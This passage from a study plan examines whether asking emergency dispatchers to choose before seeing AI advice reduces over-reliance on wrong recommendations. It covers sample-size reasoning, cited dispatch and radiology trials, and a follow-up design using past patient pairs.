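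The plan also has to cover cases where the advice is correct. A 10-point fall in over-reliance on the eight cases with wrong advice prevents 0.8 errors per person, but a 2.5-point rise in under-reliance on the other 32 cases would cancel that benefit by causing 0.8 errors. The study can detect the first change but can't reliably detect the second, because the margin of error for the difference in under-reliance is about 3 points if people reject about 10% of correct advice and the correlation between those trials is 0.1.

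An invented result might read:

> Online participants who saw the advice with the case followed 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 31% for those who made a choice before seeing it (difference 10 points, 95% confidence interval 3 to 17). The group that saw the advice with the case failed to follow 10% of right recommendations, and the group that chose first failed to follow 12% (difference 2 points, −1 to 5). Both groups missed 2% of deadlines. Choosing first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but we cannot tell whether it led to better dispatches overall.

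With these figures, people who chose first would make less than 0.2 more correct dispatches in 40.

### The follow-up with working dispatchers

Working dispatchers may start from a different level of reliance. When the AI was wrong, online participants in *AI Knows Best?* also answered wrongly 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for working tutors. The two dispatch trials had conflicting results. In Spangler and colleagues' trial, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when they couldn't.

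In Copenhagen, machine-learning alerts about possible cardiac arrests hardly changed what dispatchers did. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). About 82% of the alerts were false, so the dispatchers had some reason to discount them. If dispatchers already discount an adviser, having them record an answer before they see its advice could mainly make them reject more of its good advice.

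A live trial would take too long. The model recommended the wrong patient in about 28% of the Swedish situations in which dispatchers saw its advice. Even if all 1,245 situations had included advice, the trial would have produced about 350 wrong recommendations in nearly four years. The comparison needs 706 wrong recommendations before any allowance for repeated trials, which would take about eight years at that rate.

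The follow-up therefore uses pairs of past patients from ambulance records. The right choice is the patient with the worse vital signs on arrival, and the researcher keeps only pairs with a clear difference. Each dispatcher judges 40 pairs with advice shown immediately and 40 different pairs with advice shown only after a first answer, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The software randomizes the order of the sessions in advance. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the dispatchers themselves pressed the button that assigned each situation to advice or no advice, and some seem to have pressed it again when they got no advice. Of the 350 comparisons the researchers had to discard, 200 had started in the group without advice.

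Because each dispatcher works both ways, the sample can be much smaller. If her tendency to follow advice stays the same between sessions, the difference between her two rates has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Detecting a 10-point average difference then takes about 36 dispatchers, or 38 with a small-sample correction, which Hemming and Taljaard recommend below about 40 clusters. Comparing the first sessions alone has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it would reveal only a large carry-over effect.

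Smaller samples of professionals can be enough to detect larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Even among the very experienced radiologists, correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That drop was the effect of wrong advice, and the difference between two ways of presenting the advice is likely to be much smaller.

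The sessions should also include some control-room interruptions. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed a Welsh team of two who monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. They interacted with each other or someone else every two minutes on average. With a new pair of patients every 40 seconds, a radio message that needs a reply on every third pair would match that rate.

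Even then, the follow-up would leave out the Welsh team's first step, which is noticing that a call deserves a closer look. A first answer can't help with a patient whose call the dispatcher never opened. Wilson and colleagues consider that first step the most promising place for AI support.

Before the first session, the researcher should publish the predictions that dispatchers will follow less wrong advice after choosing first and that they will not reject more right advice. If they followed 25% of wrong advice with both screens, and the confidence interval was narrow, the online result would probably not apply to them. If they followed less of both the wrong and the right advice, choosing first would have made them more stubborn but no better at spotting the adviser's mistakes.
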